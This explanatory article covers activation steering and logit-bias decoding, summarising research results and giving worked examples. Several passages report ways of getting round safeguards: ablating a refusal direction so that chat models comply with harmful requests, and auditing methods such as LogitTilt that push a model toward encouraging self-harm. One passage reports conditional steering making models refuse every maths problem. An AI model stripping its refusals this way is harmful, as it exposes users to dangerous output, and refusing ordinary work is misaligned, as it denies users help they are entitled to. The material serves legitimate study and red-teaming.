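# Activation Steering and Logit-Bias Decoding: Controlling a Language Model Without Retraining

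## How a language model chooses words, and where a bias can be added

Activation steering and logit bias are two ways to change what a language model writes without altering its weights, the numbers it learned in training. Activation steering adds a vector (a list of numbers) to the model's internal representation of the text. Logit bias adds numbers to the model's scores for each possible next word. Someone who wants a chatbot to sound more cheerful, or never to use a certain word, could try either. Logit bias is simpler, and some companies offer it as a setting. Activation steering acts earlier, so it can influence more of the computation. The model turns its last internal representation into word scores with only a rescaling and a matrix multiplication, so in some cases the two methods may have the same effect.

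### One decoding step

A language model reads and writes text in tokens, which are words or parts of words. To produce the next token, it looks up a vector for each token so far, then updates these vectors layer by layer. The vector at a given position in the text and a given layer is called the hidden state, or activation. Llama 3.1 8B, an open-weight model that Meta released in July 2024, has 32 layers, and each hidden state has 4,096 numbers, according to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024).

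Each layer has an attention part, which brings in information from earlier positions, and a feedforward part, which works on one position at a time. Both compute an increment and add it to the hidden state:

h (after the layer) = h (before the layer) + attention increment + feedforward increment

Jurafsky and Martin (2025), in *Speech and Language Processing*, call this running sum the residual stream and describe every component as taking its input from the stream and adding its output back. This description goes back to a 2021 article in the Transformer Circuits Thread, a series by researchers at Anthropic. Steering is possible because the stream is a sum, so an engineer can add one more term and the later layers will process it along with the rest.

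After the last layer, the hidden state at the final position determines the next token. As *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) points out, that is the only position with access to the whole text. The model normalises this hidden state, which keeps its numbers within a steady range. In the version that Jurafsky and Martin describe, normalisation subtracts the average of the numbers and divides by their standard deviation. Llama models skip the subtraction and divide by the root mean square. The model then multiplies the result by a matrix called the output head, or unembedding matrix, written W_U. *A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models* (2026) gives the same steps in a formula, which in simplified notation is:

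logits = W_U · Norm(h)

probabilities = softmax(logits)

The output head has one row for each token in the vocabulary. Llama 3.1 8B has a vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens, so its output head holds roughly 524 million numbers. The model computes a token's score, called its logit, by multiplying the token's row by the normalised hidden state, entry by entry, and adding up the products.

Softmax turns logits into probabilities. It raises e (about 2.718) to the power of each logit and divides by the total, so the results add up to one. Only the differences between logits matter, so adding 5 to all of them leaves the probabilities unchanged. Adding a number b to a single token's logit multiplies that token's odds against every other token by e to the power b. A bias of 1 multiplies the odds by about 2.7, a bias of 5 by about 148, and a bias of 10 by about 22,000.

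The software then draws one token at random according to these probabilities or, at a setting called temperature zero, takes the most probable one. It appends the token to the text and repeats the whole step, so a reply of 500 tokens takes 500 steps.

Latitude's *Controlling GPT-3 with Logit Bias*, an undated post by the company behind the text game AI Dungeon, gives a worked example. Latitude asked GPT-3, a model that OpenAI introduced in 2020, for the capital of France. The token " Paris" (with its leading space) had a probability of 41 percent, and " par" had 13 percent. Latitude then added −1 to the logit of " Paris". Its probability fell to 20 percent, about what the softmax formula predicts, while " par" rose to 18 percent. At temperature zero the answer was still "Paris". With a bias of −10, GPT-3 gave the same answer in lower case, "paris", which it writes with the two tokens " par"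 and "is".

### Two places to add a vector

Activation steering changes the hidden state at some layer:

h → h + α · v

Here v is the steering vector and α is the steering strength, a number that scales v. In Llama 3.1 8B, the steering vector has 4,096 numbers, as does the hidden state. Engineers often build the vector by comparing the model's activations on contrasting texts. They also choose the layer and token positions where it is added.

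Logit bias changes the scores after the output head:

logits → logits + b

A bias vector b for Llama 3.1 8B has about 128,000 numbers, one for each token in the vocabulary, though most can be zero. A fixed bias stays the same at every decoding step, whatever the text so far.

The two edits need different kinds of access. To add a steering vector, an engineer must interrupt the model's computation partway through, which requires either a copy of the weights or the cooperation of the company that runs the model. For logit bias, a setting in a public interface can be enough. OpenAI's *Create chat completion*, a reference page for developers, describes a setting that takes a list of tokens, each with a value from −100 to 100, and adds those values to the logits before sampling. Values between −1 and 1 make a token slightly more or less likely, while values near −100 or 100 should ban or force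 it. Support for settings varies by model, particularly among newer reasoning models, according to the same page, and as of December 2026 OpenAI describes logit bias as available only on "supported" models.

An edit to the hidden state can also affect later steps through attention. At each layer, the model computes a key vector and a value vector from the hidden state at every position. When it processes a later token, it computes a query vector and compares it with all the earlier keys. The better a key matches the query, the more of the corresponding value goes into the new token's hidden state. Software stores the keys and values in a key-value cache to avoid recomputing them at every step. In Llama 3.1 8B, each token adds 65,536 numbers to this cache.

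Suppose an engineer adds a steering vector after layer 15, at a single word of the prompt. Layers 16 to 32 then compute that word's keys and values from the altered hidden state, and the cache stores them. Every later token can attend to them, even though the engineer made the edit only once.

Turner, Thiergart and colleagues (2023) relied on this effect in *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering*. They added a vector at one layer and at only some positions of the prompt, then let the model continue as usual. In one example, they made a vector by subtracting the activations for "Hate" from those for "Love", and added it while the model processed the prompt "I hate you because". The model continued, "you are so beautiful and I want to be with you forever." They also tested a vector for the topic of weddings in GPT-2-XL. When they added it at the best layer, more than 90 percent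 of completions contained wedding-related words, compared with about 2 percent without it.

A logit bias leaves no such trace in the cache, so it affects later text only through the token the software picks. That effect can be large, since one different word may change the rest of a sentence, but a lasting preference requires applying the bias at every step.

A vector added after the last layer affects no stored keys or values, because no attention follows. The normalisation and the output head turn it into a change in the logits. This makes the edit close to a logit bias, though the normalisation makes the match inexact. Experiments are needed to determine whether edits at earlier layers achieve something that a logit bias cannot.

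### Steering as a form of adaptation

Developers more often change a model's behaviour by prompting, which puts instructions or examples in the text the model reads, or by fine-tuning, which continues the model's training and so changes its weights. Low-rank adapters are a kind of fine-tuning that needs less compute. They leave the original weights unchanged and train small matrices that modify the effect of those weights. In *From Weights to Activations*, Ostermann, Gurgurov and colleagues (2026) argue that steering should be classed with these methods. They compare a model's behaviour to a path through a landscape, where fine-tuning reshapes the landscape, prompting moves the starting point, and steering deflects the path along the way.

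Ostermann and colleagues base their case on a broad definition of adaptation as any systematic method that reliably changes a model's behaviour to meet new requirements. They rate each method on eight criteria, using results from earlier papers. They rate full fine-tuning as reliable and good at generalising to new settings, but it needs a lot of compute and data and is hard to reverse. Prompting needs little compute and is easy to undo, but it is sensitive to wording. Low-rank adapters are reliable and removable but still need a training run. Steering with vectors from contrasting texts rates well on reliability, compute, data needs and reversibility, but the evidence on generalisation is mixed. They therefore recommend fine-tuning for broad, permanent changes and steering for temporary or conditional ones.

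The definition seems reasonable, but much of the argument depends on the word "reliably". A steering vector that fails on unfamiliar prompts meets the definition only within a narrow range. The ratings are also qualitative, and Ostermann and colleagues call them indicative. Their scheme covers weights, inputs and activations, but not logit bias. Logit bias is systematic and easy to reverse, so it could meet the same definition wherever it changes behaviour reliably enough.

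### Utility and robustness

An edit can produce the behaviour a developer wants and still make the model worse in other ways. Utility is how well the edited model still does its ordinary work. Researchers measure it with benchmarks of knowledge and reasoning, and by checking whether the text remains fluent and coherent. It is close to what Ostermann and colleagues call specificity, which means that changing one behaviour does not affect others.

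Robustness is how far the model's intended behaviour survives adversarial or unfamiliar prompts. The most important case is refusing harmful requests, even when users write prompts carefully to get around the refusal. Robustness is a stricter requirement than the "reliability" in Ostermann and colleagues' list, which concerns stable behaviour on similar inputs. They caution that steering alone does not guarantee robustness or safety.

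A steered model can be less robust even if its utility is unchanged. For example, it might answer exam questions as well as before but comply with a dangerous request it used to refuse.

### A short history

Ostermann and colleagues trace the steering of text back to 2017, when Alec Radford and colleagues at OpenAI found a "sentiment neuron". Fixing the value of this single unit in a network made the generated text more positive or more negative.

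*Plug and Play Language Models* (Dathathri, Madotto and colleagues, 2019) used a separate classifier to steer a large language model. The classifier could be as simple as a list of words on the desired topic. During sampling, the method adjusted the hidden activations in the direction that would make the text fit the topic better. It didn't retrain the language model, but it needed a backward pass through the network as well as the usual forward one. The adjustment also depended on the text so far, unlike a steering vector that an engineer computes once and reuses.

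Logit bias reached the public through commercial interfaces. When Latitude wrote its post, around the end of 2020, the GPT-3 beta was six months old and a request could include biases for up to 300 tokens. Latitude used them to let players ban words from their stories. AI21's *Logit bias* documents a similar setting for the company's Jurassic-2 models.

Steering by addition drew wide attention in 2023. LessWrong's topic page *Activation Engineering* lists the post "Steering GPT-2-XL by adding an activation vector" under 13 May 2023. The paper by Turner and colleagues followed in August. Their method computes a steering vector as the difference between the activations for two prompts, without the optimisation that some earlier methods needed. They compared the vectors to "virtual bias terms". In October, *Representation Engineering* (Zou, Phan and colleagues, 2023) named the wider field and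 applied such methods to honesty, harmlessness and power-seeking.

Research on steering has grown quickly. Ostermann and colleagues searched the abstracts of major language-processing and machine-learning conferences for papers on adapting models, and found 3 from 2020 that mentioned steering and 188 from 2025. Prompting was still far more common, with almost 1,800 papers in 2025. These are keyword counts, so they may include papers that use "steer" in another sense.

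Research on steering has mostly treated edits to the output as a separate subject. *Taxonomy, Opportunities, and Challenges of Representation Engineering for Large Language Models* (Wehner, Abdelnabi and colleagues, 2025), a survey of more than 130 papers, compares representation engineering with methods that act during decoding but leaves those methods out of its taxonomy.

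## How steering vectors are made and added to hidden activations

To make most steering vectors, an engineer collects texts that show a behaviour and texts that don't, records the model's hidden states on both sets, and subtracts the second set's average from the first's. This relies on the linear representation hypothesis, that a model represents concepts as directions in its activation space. If that is true, moving a hidden state along a concept's direction should strengthen the concept.

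### Difference of means

Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues (2023), in *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition*, turned the subtraction into a widely used recipe. They worked with Llama 2 Chat, a family of Meta's chat models, and seven behaviours. These included refusal, sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and corrigibility (accepting correction from humans). Contrastive activation addition has four steps:

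1. Write pairs of texts. Each pair contains the same two-option question twice, once ending with the answer letter A and once with B. The positive text ends with the letter that matches the behaviour. For example, one corrigibility question asks whether the model consents to a change that would make it use more slang, and the positive answer is yes.
2. Run the model on both texts and record the hidden state at one layer, at the position of the answer letter.
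3. Subtract the negative hidden state from the positive one, and average the differences over all pairs.
4. While the model writes a reply, add the result, multiplied by a steering strength, at every position after the user's prompt.

With N pairs, the steering vector is:

v = (1/N) · Σ (h⁺ − h⁻)

The edit itself is the usual one, h' = h + α · v.

When Panickssery and colleagues let the model continue after the answer letter, it typically went on to justify that answer. The hidden state at the letter therefore seems to represent the position the model is about to justify, which makes it a reasonable place to look for sycophancy. The two texts in a pair differ by only one token, so subtracting one hidden state from the other cancels what the texts share. The difference between "A" and "B" remains within each pair, but it averages out across pairs if each letter is the positive answer about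 equally often.

Suppose hidden states had only two numbers, and an engineer wanted a vector for cheerfulness. These invented activations come from three pairs of texts:

| Pair | Cheerful text | Gloomy text | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (5, 6) | (1, 1) | (4, 5) |
| 2 | (3, 5) | (2, 3) | (1, 2) |
| 3 | (4, 7) | (0, 2) | (4, 5) |
| Average | (4, 6) | (1, 2) | (3, 4) |

The steering vector is (3, 4). If the model's hidden state on a new text is (2, 1), steering with strength α = 0.5 changes it to (3.5, 3). Using α = −0.5 instead gives (0.5, −1), which should make the text gloomier.

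Panickssery and colleagues used between 290 and 1,000 pairs per behaviour, and each vector took about five minutes to make on one graphics processor (GPU). In the 13-billion-parameter model, adding the corrigibility vector at a strength of 1 raised the average probability of the corrigible answer from 0.57 to 0.83, and subtracting it lowered the probability to 0.45. Adding the sycophancy vector had little effect, changing the average probability of the sycophantic answer from 0.63 to 0.60.

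### Other ways to find a direction

Wehner and colleagues sort the methods for making steering vectors into three groups. The first group uses the model's activations on chosen inputs, as contrastive activation addition does. The second searches for a change to the activations that produces the desired outputs, and the third learns a large set of features without labels and then looks for a useful one.

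The method that needs the least data is activation addition, which uses only one pair of prompts, such as "Love" and "Hate". Turner and colleagues pad the shorter prompt so that both have the same number of tokens, then subtract one prompt's activations from the other's at every position to get one vector per position. They multiply these vectors by a strength, typically below 15, and add them to the activations of the user's prompt from a chosen position onwards. One pair is quick to try, but the vectors also capture any other differences between the two prompts. Panickssery and colleagues argue that averaging over hundreds of pairs reduces this noise, and they describe the single-pair method as inconsistent across behaviours and prompts. The two methods are otherwise similar, and *Patterns and Mechanisms of Contrastive Activation Engineering* (2025) uses the same formula for both, with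 either one pair or the average of many.

A linear probe is a simple classifier trained on hidden states. It learns a weight vector w and a constant b, and predicts that a text shows the concept when w · h + b is above zero. The weight vector is a direction in activation space, so an engineer can use it for steering. The training examples need labels but don't have to come in pairs. A probe's weights can point in a different direction from the difference of means, because the probe is trained to separate the two classes as well as possible and can use features that predict the behaviour without causing it.

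Probes can also show where to steer. *Creating Steering Vectors via Input Optimisation* (Akar, 2026) describes one example, inference-time intervention, a 2023 method for making models more truthful. The method trains a probe for each attention head (one of the parallel units in a layer's attention mechanism) to tell true answers from false ones. It selects the heads whose probes predict best, then shifts each selected head's activations along that head's own difference of means. According to Turner and colleagues, the method needs dozens of examples.

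Principal component analysis finds the direction along which a set of points varies most. Zou and colleagues apply it to the differences between paired activations and use the first principal component as the steering vector. Lee, Padhi and colleagues (2024), in *Programming Refusal with Conditional Activation Steering*, instead apply it to the positive and negative activations together, after subtracting their overall average. To make a refusal vector, they combined 100 harmless instructions with 100 pairs of opening phrases, such as "Sorry I can't" and "Sure! Let me", which gave 10,000 contrasting pairs. They averaged the hidden states over the tokens of each opening phrase.

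The first principal component often resembles the difference of means, but its sign is arbitrary, so the engineer must check which direction strengthens the behaviour. If the texts vary more in topic than in behaviour, the component may capture the topic instead. Closely matched pairs reduce that risk.

A sparse autoencoder is a second, smaller network that learns to rebuild hidden states as sums of directions called features. It learns many features, but only a few are active at a time. The autoencoder needs no labels, but it must be trained separately on a large collection of activations. A researcher then looks for a feature that is active on texts about the desired concept and uses its direction as the steering vector. Akar judges that such vectors are harder to evaluate and have shown no clear advantage over simpler ones in comparable settings.

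An engineer can also train the vector directly. The model's weights stay fixed while gradient descent, the usual training procedure for neural networks, adjusts the vector until the model produces the desired text. Turner and colleagues cite a 2022 method that trained a separate vector for each target sentence and made the model reproduce the sentences almost perfectly. Wehner and colleagues describe a later method that uses pairs of preferred and rejected replies and trains one vector to make the preferred replies more likely. The engineer then adds this vector to the hidden activations when the model processes new prompts.

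### Vectors trained by reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task many times, and training makes the rewarded attempts more likely. Developers use it to train models that reason at length before answering, and it normally changes all of a model's weights. In *Steering LLM Reasoning Through Bias-Only Adaptation*, Sinii, Gorbatovski and colleagues (2025) kept the weights fixed and trained one steering vector per layer, which the model added to that layer's output at every step. The model wrote several solutions to each maths problem, and a solution earned a reward if it gave the correct final answer in a required format.

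Sinii and colleagues tested seven models on six maths benchmarks. With steering vectors, the average accuracy of Alibaba's open-weight model Qwen2.5-14B rose from 26.1 to 42.3 percent. Training all the weights gave 41.3 percent. The vectors contained about 245,000 numbers, while the model has 14.7 billion weights. Results were similarly close for five of the other models. The exception was the base version of Llama 3.1 8B, which had not been trained to follow instructions. Its accuracy rose from 3.9 to 9.1 percent with vectors, about 70 percent of the gain from full training, which reached 11.5 percent.

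Some of these gains probably reflect the answer format. Qwen2.5-1.5B solved 0.9 percent of the problems in one benchmark before training and 57.5 percent with vectors. The model seems unlikely to have learned that much mathematics from training so few numbers. Sinii and colleagues connect their results to earlier evidence that this kind of training mainly amplifies reasoning the base model can already do.

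*Label-Free Steering* (Vakada, Li and Ji, September 2026) trains steering vectors on the model's own majority vote, which removes the need for correct answers. The model attempts each problem 32 to 64 times, and the most common final answer serves as the label. An attempt earns +1 if it agrees with the label and −1 otherwise. The training adjusts 100,352 numbers, one vector of 3,584 for each of 28 layers.

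Vakada and colleagues also derive a limit on how often the vote is wrong. If the correct answer is more probable than every wrong one by a margin Δ, and there are K possible answers and G independent attempts, then:

probability of a wrong label ≤ (K − 1) · exp(−G · Δ² / 2)

With five possible answers, 64 attempts and a margin of 0.5, this is about 0.1 percent. But if the model's most probable answer is wrong, more attempts make the wrong label more certain, and training reinforces the mistake.

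They compared the method with several alternatives on MATH-500, a benchmark of 500 maths problems:

| Method | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-Math-7B |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 45.9% | 56.0% |
| Majority vote, no training | 73.4% | 65.5% |
| Steering vectors, trained without labels | 76.7% | 79.5% |
| Steering vectors, trained with labels | 75.5% | 77.3% |
| All weights, trained without labels | 77.0% | 83.8% |
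| All weights, trained with labels | 87.9% | 85.1% |

For Qwen2.5-7B, taking a vote among many attempts at each question achieved most of the gain from label-free vectors, which need only one attempt. The vectors took under 5 GPU-hours to train, compared with about 80 for all the weights. But when correct answers were available, training all the weights did much better on this model, which suggests that the vectors' maximum possible gain is smaller.

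Vakada and colleagues trained the label-free vectors on the same 500 problems they used for testing, though without the answers. They therefore also tested the vectors on 4,500 other problems. Accuracy on these rose from 46.3 percent to 70.9 percent for Qwen2.5-7B, and from 52.5 percent to 75.4 percent for the maths model, so the gains extended beyond the training problems.

The method also raised scores on image and audio benchmarks, but by less, and the results had some flaws. On one image benchmark, the steered model answered "0" to all 49 questions about the difference between two people's ages. On the audio benchmark, one type of question, counting speech sounds, accounted for about two-thirds of the improvement.

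All these trained vectors are fixed biases inside the network, and the one at the last layer comes close to being a logit bias.

### Ways to apply a vector

Plain addition shifts every hidden state by the same amount, including those that already show much of the behaviour. *Refusal in LLMs is an Affine Function* (Marshall, Scherlis and Belrose, 2024) points out that the result therefore depends on the prompt as well as on α. At a given strength, the model may comply with harmless requests but still refuse harmful ones.

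If the aim is to eliminate a behaviour, an engineer can remove its direction instead. Let v̂ be the steering vector scaled to length 1. The product h · v̂ measures how far the hidden state extends along that direction, and removal subtracts exactly that much:

h' = h − (h · v̂) v̂

In the cheerfulness example, v has length 5, so v̂ is (0.6, 0.8). The hidden state (2, 1) extends 2.0 units along v̂, and removing that component leaves (0.8, −0.6), which has no component along v̂. The engineer doesn't need to choose a strength, because the formula subtracts each hidden state's own component along v̂.

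In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024), Andy Arditi and colleagues found a refusal direction by difference of means and removed it from the activations at all layers and token positions. Chat models that had refused nearly all of 100 harmful requests then refused far fewer. Adding the direction made the models refuse harmless requests.

A single direction may not capture every kind of refusal. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) derived several directions from different kinds of refusal. Adding any of them had broadly similar effects, but removing them gave more varied results. A direction built from a mixture of 11 kinds suppressed refusal broadly. The kinds therefore seem to overlap largely but not completely, so removing a direction derived from one kind may leave some of the others.

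Removal also relies on zero meaning that the behaviour is absent. In the example, gloomy texts average 2.2 units along v̂ and cheerful texts 7.2, so setting the value to 0 makes the hidden state unlike either group. Marshall and colleagues saw the practical effect in Hermes Eagle RWKV v5, which has a different architecture. When they removed its refusal direction, the model produced strings of numbers and fragments of words.

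Their correction, affine concept editing, replaces the removed part with the average from texts without the behaviour, then adds the steering vector:

h' = h − (h · v̂) v̂ + (m · v̂) v̂ + α · v

Here m is the average hidden state on texts without the behaviour. In the example, α = 0 sets every hidden state's component along v̂ to 2.2, the gloomy average, and α = 1 sets it to 7.2, the cheerful average. On the RWKV model, the corrected edit produced coherent text. On Llama 3 8B, it made refusal depend much more on α and less on the prompt, though control was imperfect. The best values of α were about −0.5 and 1.5, slightly beyond the two averages.

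Addition can also change the length of a hidden state. The state (2, 1) has a length of about 2.2, and adding half of v makes it 4.6. With a large α, the steering vector can dominate everything else in the hidden state once the next layer normalises it. Rotation keeps the length the same. The engineer chooses a plane that contains the behaviour's direction and rotates the part of the hidden state in that plane, leaving the rest unchanged. Rotating (2, 1) until it points in the same direction as v gives about (1.3, 1.8), which still has a length of about 2.2. *Don't Lose Focus* (2026) describes a method of this kind called Angular Steering. One variant rotates a hidden state only if it already points partly towards the behaviour, so unrelated text is less affected.

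### Steering only when a condition is met

A refusal vector applied to every prompt makes a model refuse harmless requests too. Lee and colleagues designed conditional activation steering, or CAST, to prevent this. It uses a behaviour vector v, which produces the refusal, and a condition vector c, which detects the kind of prompt that should trigger it:

h' = h + g · α · v

The switch g is either 1 or 0. To set it, the software projects the hidden state onto c, computes the cosine similarity between the hidden state and its projection, which measures how closely they align, and compares the result with a threshold. Depending on the layer, a similarity above or below the threshold may trigger steering. In Hermes 2 Pro, a model based on Llama 3, steering began when the similarity at layer 7 was below 0.048.

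To make the condition vector, Lee and colleagues generated 4,050 harmful prompts in 45 categories and paired each with a harmless instruction. They then searched automatically for the layer, threshold and direction of comparison that best separated the two groups. Developers can combine conditions, for example to refuse requests that involve either hate speech or legal advice. They can also reverse a condition, so that a health assistant refuses everything unrelated to health.

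On new prompts, CAST raised Hermes 2 Pro's refusal rate from 19.3 percent to 83.3 percent for harmful requests, and from 1.0 percent to 2.4 percent for harmless ones. But the harmful test prompts came from the same 45 categories as the training prompts, and the harmless prompts in both sets came from the same collection, so the test gives little evidence of how CAST would handle unfamiliar requests.

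*AlphaSteer* (2025) found that every model it tested with CAST scored 0 percent on two sets of maths problems. In Llama 3.1 8B, most of the problems fell on the harmful side of the threshold, so the model refused to answer them.

An all-or-nothing switch also forces a trade-off. *Dynamically Scaled Activation Steering* (2025) notes that if the condition is strict, the software often doesn't steer at all, and raising α can't help. Its method instead varies the steering strength with the input.

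### Choosing the layer, positions and strength

Researchers usually choose a layer by trying them all. Panickssery and colleagues added their vectors at each layer in turn, with strengths of 1 and −1, and measured the effect on 50 questions per behaviour. The vectors worked best at layer 13 and its neighbours in the 7-billion-parameter model, and usually at layer 14 or 15 in the 13-billion-parameter model. The team made the vectors without these questions, but used them both to choose the layer and to report the results, so the reported effects may be somewhat too large.

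*Scaling laws for activation steering with Llama 2 models and refusal mechanisms* (2025) applied the same kind of sweep to models with up to 70 billion parameters. Marshall and colleagues narrowed the search, reading a sample of steered replies and picking a layer near the middle, because a poor choice either had no effect or produced nonsense. The best layer can be much earlier, as in the 48-layer GPT-2-XL, where Turner and colleagues' wedding vector worked best at layer 6. Some methods steer at several layers at once, with a separate vector for each.

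Engineers choose token positions twice, once for recording activations and once for adding the vector. They often record at the last token of the prompt, just before the model begins its reply. The best position can depend on the markers that a chat model places around each message. *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* (2026) reads the refusal direction at the last token in Qwen3-8B but at the fifth from last in Llama 3.1 8B. Engineers can add the vector at a few tokens of the prompt, at every position in the text, or at some number in between. Panickssery and colleagues suggest that steering fewer, better-chosen positions might allow stronger steering before the text deteriorates.

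Steering strengths are hard to compare across papers because some researchers scale the steering vector to length 1 and others keep its original length, so α = 1 can mean a small push or a large one. Hidden states also tend to be longer in later layers, so the same push has less effect there. Panickssery and colleagues gave their vectors for different behaviours the same length within each layer, but let the length vary between layers. They acknowledge that this could have influenced which layer looked best, because they compared layers at a constant strength and tried other strengths only at the layer that performed best.

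Engineers usually choose α by raising it until the behaviour is strong enough, stopping before the writing suffers. More careful studies choose it on separate data. *PatchBench* (2026), which compares refusal steering with and without a condition, selects the strength on a validation set and uses it for both versions. *What Does Activation Steering Control?* (2026) fixes the vector, layer, position and strength before looking at any test answers. It also adds random vectors of the same length as a control. If random vectors change the model's answers as much as the steering vector does, the effect comes from disturbing the activations and not from the steering vector's direction.

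## How logit biases are made, and what tests of them found

A developer can write a logit bias by hand, choosing a number for each of a few tokens and leaving the rest at zero. This works for a short list of forbidden words, but a style such as politeness depends slightly on thousands of tokens, too many to set sensibly by hand. Researchers have therefore found ways to compute a bias for every token in the vocabulary. Some of these biases are fixed, while others change with the text so far.

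### Biases set by hand, and bans

The most extreme bias is minus infinity, which bans a token. Since e to the power of minus infinity is zero, softmax gives the token a probability of exactly zero. The other tokens share its probability in proportion to their own:

p'(v) = p(v) / (1 − p(banned token))

In Latitude's example, " Paris" had a probability of 41 percent, so banning it would raise " par" from 13 percent to 13/0.59, or about 22 percent. A bias of −100 is practically a ban, because it multiplies the token's odds by about 4 × 10⁻⁴⁴.

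A ban applies to a token, not to a word or an idea. "Thanks" and " thanks" are different tokens, so a developer has to list both. The model can also spell a banned word with smaller tokens, as GPT-3 did when it wrote "paris". Banning those tokens as well may block unrelated words that contain them. A ban also covers every meaning of a word, so a developer who bans " bank" to keep a chatbot away from finance also stops it from using the word about a river.

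Decoding software often bans different tokens at each step. Top-k sampling, a common setting, bans all but the k most probable tokens, so the model can't pick a very unlikely one by chance. Several methods for computing biases include a similar filter. Without one, a bias that covers the whole vocabulary could promote tokens that make no sense in context.

### Biases from word counts

An, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Steering Language Models Before They Speak*, score each token by how typical it is of a style. Their method, SWAI, needs texts labelled by style, such as news articles written for elementary, intermediate and advanced readers. It doesn't need any training or a second model. For each token v, it compares the token's odds in texts of the target style with its odds in all the other texts:

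s(v) = log [(c₁ + a) / (N₁ + A − c₁ − a)] − log [(c₂ + a) / (N₂ + A − c₂ − a)]

In this formula, c₁ is the number of times the token appears in the target texts, and N₁ is the total number of tokens in those texts. The counts for the other texts are c₂ and N₂. The value of a is 1 percent of the token's count in all the texts, with a minimum of 0.01, and A is the sum of a over the vocabulary. The formula includes a to avoid taking the logarithm of zero when a token is missing from one group.

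A rare token can get a high score by chance, so SWAI divides the score by an estimate of its standard error:

z(v) = s(v) / √[1/(c₁ + a) + 1/(c₂ + a)]

Suppose each group of texts contains 10,000 tokens. A token that appears 100 times in the target texts and 50 times in the others has s = 0.68 and z = 4.0. A token that appears 4 times in the target texts and twice in the others has the same s, but its z is only 0.8.

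At each decoding step, SWAI takes the model's K = 100 most probable tokens, finds the 50 with the highest scores z, and adds the same constant, δ = 1.5, to each of their logits, however high the score. This multiplies their odds relative to any unboosted token by about 4.5. The table of scores is fixed, but the set of boosted tokens changes from step to step because the 100 candidates do.

The scores can capture some grammar as well as vocabulary. The tokens most typical of elementary texts include " people", " very" and the full stop, which probably ranks high because the sentences are shorter. The comma is among the tokens most typical of advanced texts.

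An and colleagues had Llama 3.1 8B rewrite news articles at one of the three reading levels, and OpenAI's GPT-4o judged the level of each result. In a second test, Llama rewrote requests to be polite, neutral or impolite. The comparison included GeDi and DExperts, two methods from 2021 that run extra models alongside the main one. Perplexity measures how unexpected a text is to a language model, and a lower value usually means more fluent text.

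| Method | Reading level, accuracy | Politeness, accuracy | Politeness, perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 37.1% | 56.7% | 18.6 |
| GeDi | 39.0% | 22.1% | 52.0 |
| DExperts | 35.1% | 68.8% | 15.6 |
| SWAI | 84.5% | 77.2% | 25.9 |

The gap between SWAI and prompting on reading level is misleadingly large because An and colleagues used the base version of Llama, which has no training in following instructions. Guessing among three levels would score about 33 percent, so the prompting result mainly indicates that the base model ignored the request. A chat model would probably do much better. The DExperts baseline also seems to have failed on this task. Its chance-corrected agreement with the intended levels was zero, as it would be if GPT-4o had assigned all its texts to the same level.

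Tests with altered score tables provide better evidence for SWAI. When An and colleagues shuffled the scores among the tokens, accuracy on reading level fell by 28 to 46 points. When they aimed for elementary texts but used the table for advanced ones, accuracy fell from 91.7 to 9.5 percent. The effect therefore depends on which tokens get the boost, not just on disturbing the logits. Three human annotators recognised the intended level in 78 percent of elementary texts, 63 percent of intermediate ones and 73 percent of advanced ones.

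Accuracy on reading level also depended on the strength of the boost, δ. It was 64.7 percent with δ = 1.0, rose to 84.5 percent at 1.5, and fell again at 2.0 and 2.5. An and colleagues attribute the decline to the bias overriding the model's predictions of what fits the context. Their main result uses the best of the four settings, so it may be slightly too high.

Results were mixed on the toxicity test, which required both toxic and harmless continuations. SWAI had the highest accuracy, at 78.3 percent compared with 76.9 percent for DExperts, but it produced toxic text in only 38.5 percent of the cases that required it. DExperts had the higher F1, a measure that combines precision and recall, at 0.585 compared with 0.552. The two F1 figures may not be comparable. Applying the usual formula to the reported precision and recall gives SWAI's F1 but not that of DExperts, which suggests the two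 were averaged differently.

The toxicity scores also show a weakness of counting words. The tokens most typical of toxic texts include many insults and obscenities, but also " her", " black" and " woman". Those most typical of non-toxic texts include " government", " company" and " officials". A bias towards non-toxic text therefore favours the vocabulary of news reports and tends to leave out words for groups who are often targets of abuse.

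### Biases from the model's own predictions

A language model already has information about which words go with a behaviour, so a developer can query it instead of collecting labelled texts. *BLOOM-WILT* (Skapars and Manino, 2026) tested this idea as part of a system for finding harmful behaviour in models before release. The system extends BLOOM, an auditing tool in which one model invents scenarios and plays the user, the model under test replies, and a judge rates how strongly the replies show a given behaviour. It adds several ways to push the tested model towards the behaviour, to find rare examples sooner.

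One of these, TokenBias, is a fixed bias. The prompt q asks the tested model to list words related to the behaviour, and the software starts the answer for it with "Sure, here are some words:". The model's probabilities for the next token then give the bias:

b = λ · log p(· | q)

The software computes b in a single forward pass and adds it to the logits at every later decoding step. In the main test, λ was 0.5, so if one token is 1,000 times as probable as another at the start of the word list, the bias multiplies its odds against the other by the square root of 1,000, or about 32. Because the probabilities cover only the next token, the bias favours tokens that could begin the list and may miss later pieces of longer words.

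LogitTilt, which Skapars and Manino also developed, recomputes its bias at every step:

logits = log p(· | x) + β · log p(· | s, x)

Here x is the conversation so far, including the part of the reply the model has already written. The instruction s tells the model to show the behaviour, and usually comes with a short opening phrase that makes refusal less likely. The tested model makes two predictions at each step, one with the instruction and one without. A token scores highly if it is probable in both predictions. LogitTilt also bans any token whose probability without the instruction is below 0.0001.

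The main test measured how strongly the small model Qwen3.5-4B encouraged self-harm in 100 scenarios. A third output-side method, BEAST-out, doesn't use a bias. It tries several continuations of the reply and keeps those that the judge model considers closest to the behaviour. The scores below are average ratings, converted to percentages:

| Method | Gemma 4 as judge | Claude Sonnet 4.6 as judge |
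|---|---|---|
| No steering, best of 8 attempts | 51.0% | 44.3% |
| BEAST-out | 51.3% | 45.5% |
| TokenBias | 64.7% | 44.9% |
| LogitTilt | 99.5% | 96.0% |

TokenBias appeared to help when Gemma 4 was the judge, but when Claude Sonnet 4.6 judged the same conversations, it did no better than repeated sampling without steering. The apparent gain may therefore reflect Gemma's scoring rather than a real change in behaviour. The attempt kept for each scenario was also chosen partly using Gemma's ratings, so those ratings are probably somewhat too high. LogitTilt's advantage was large with both judges.

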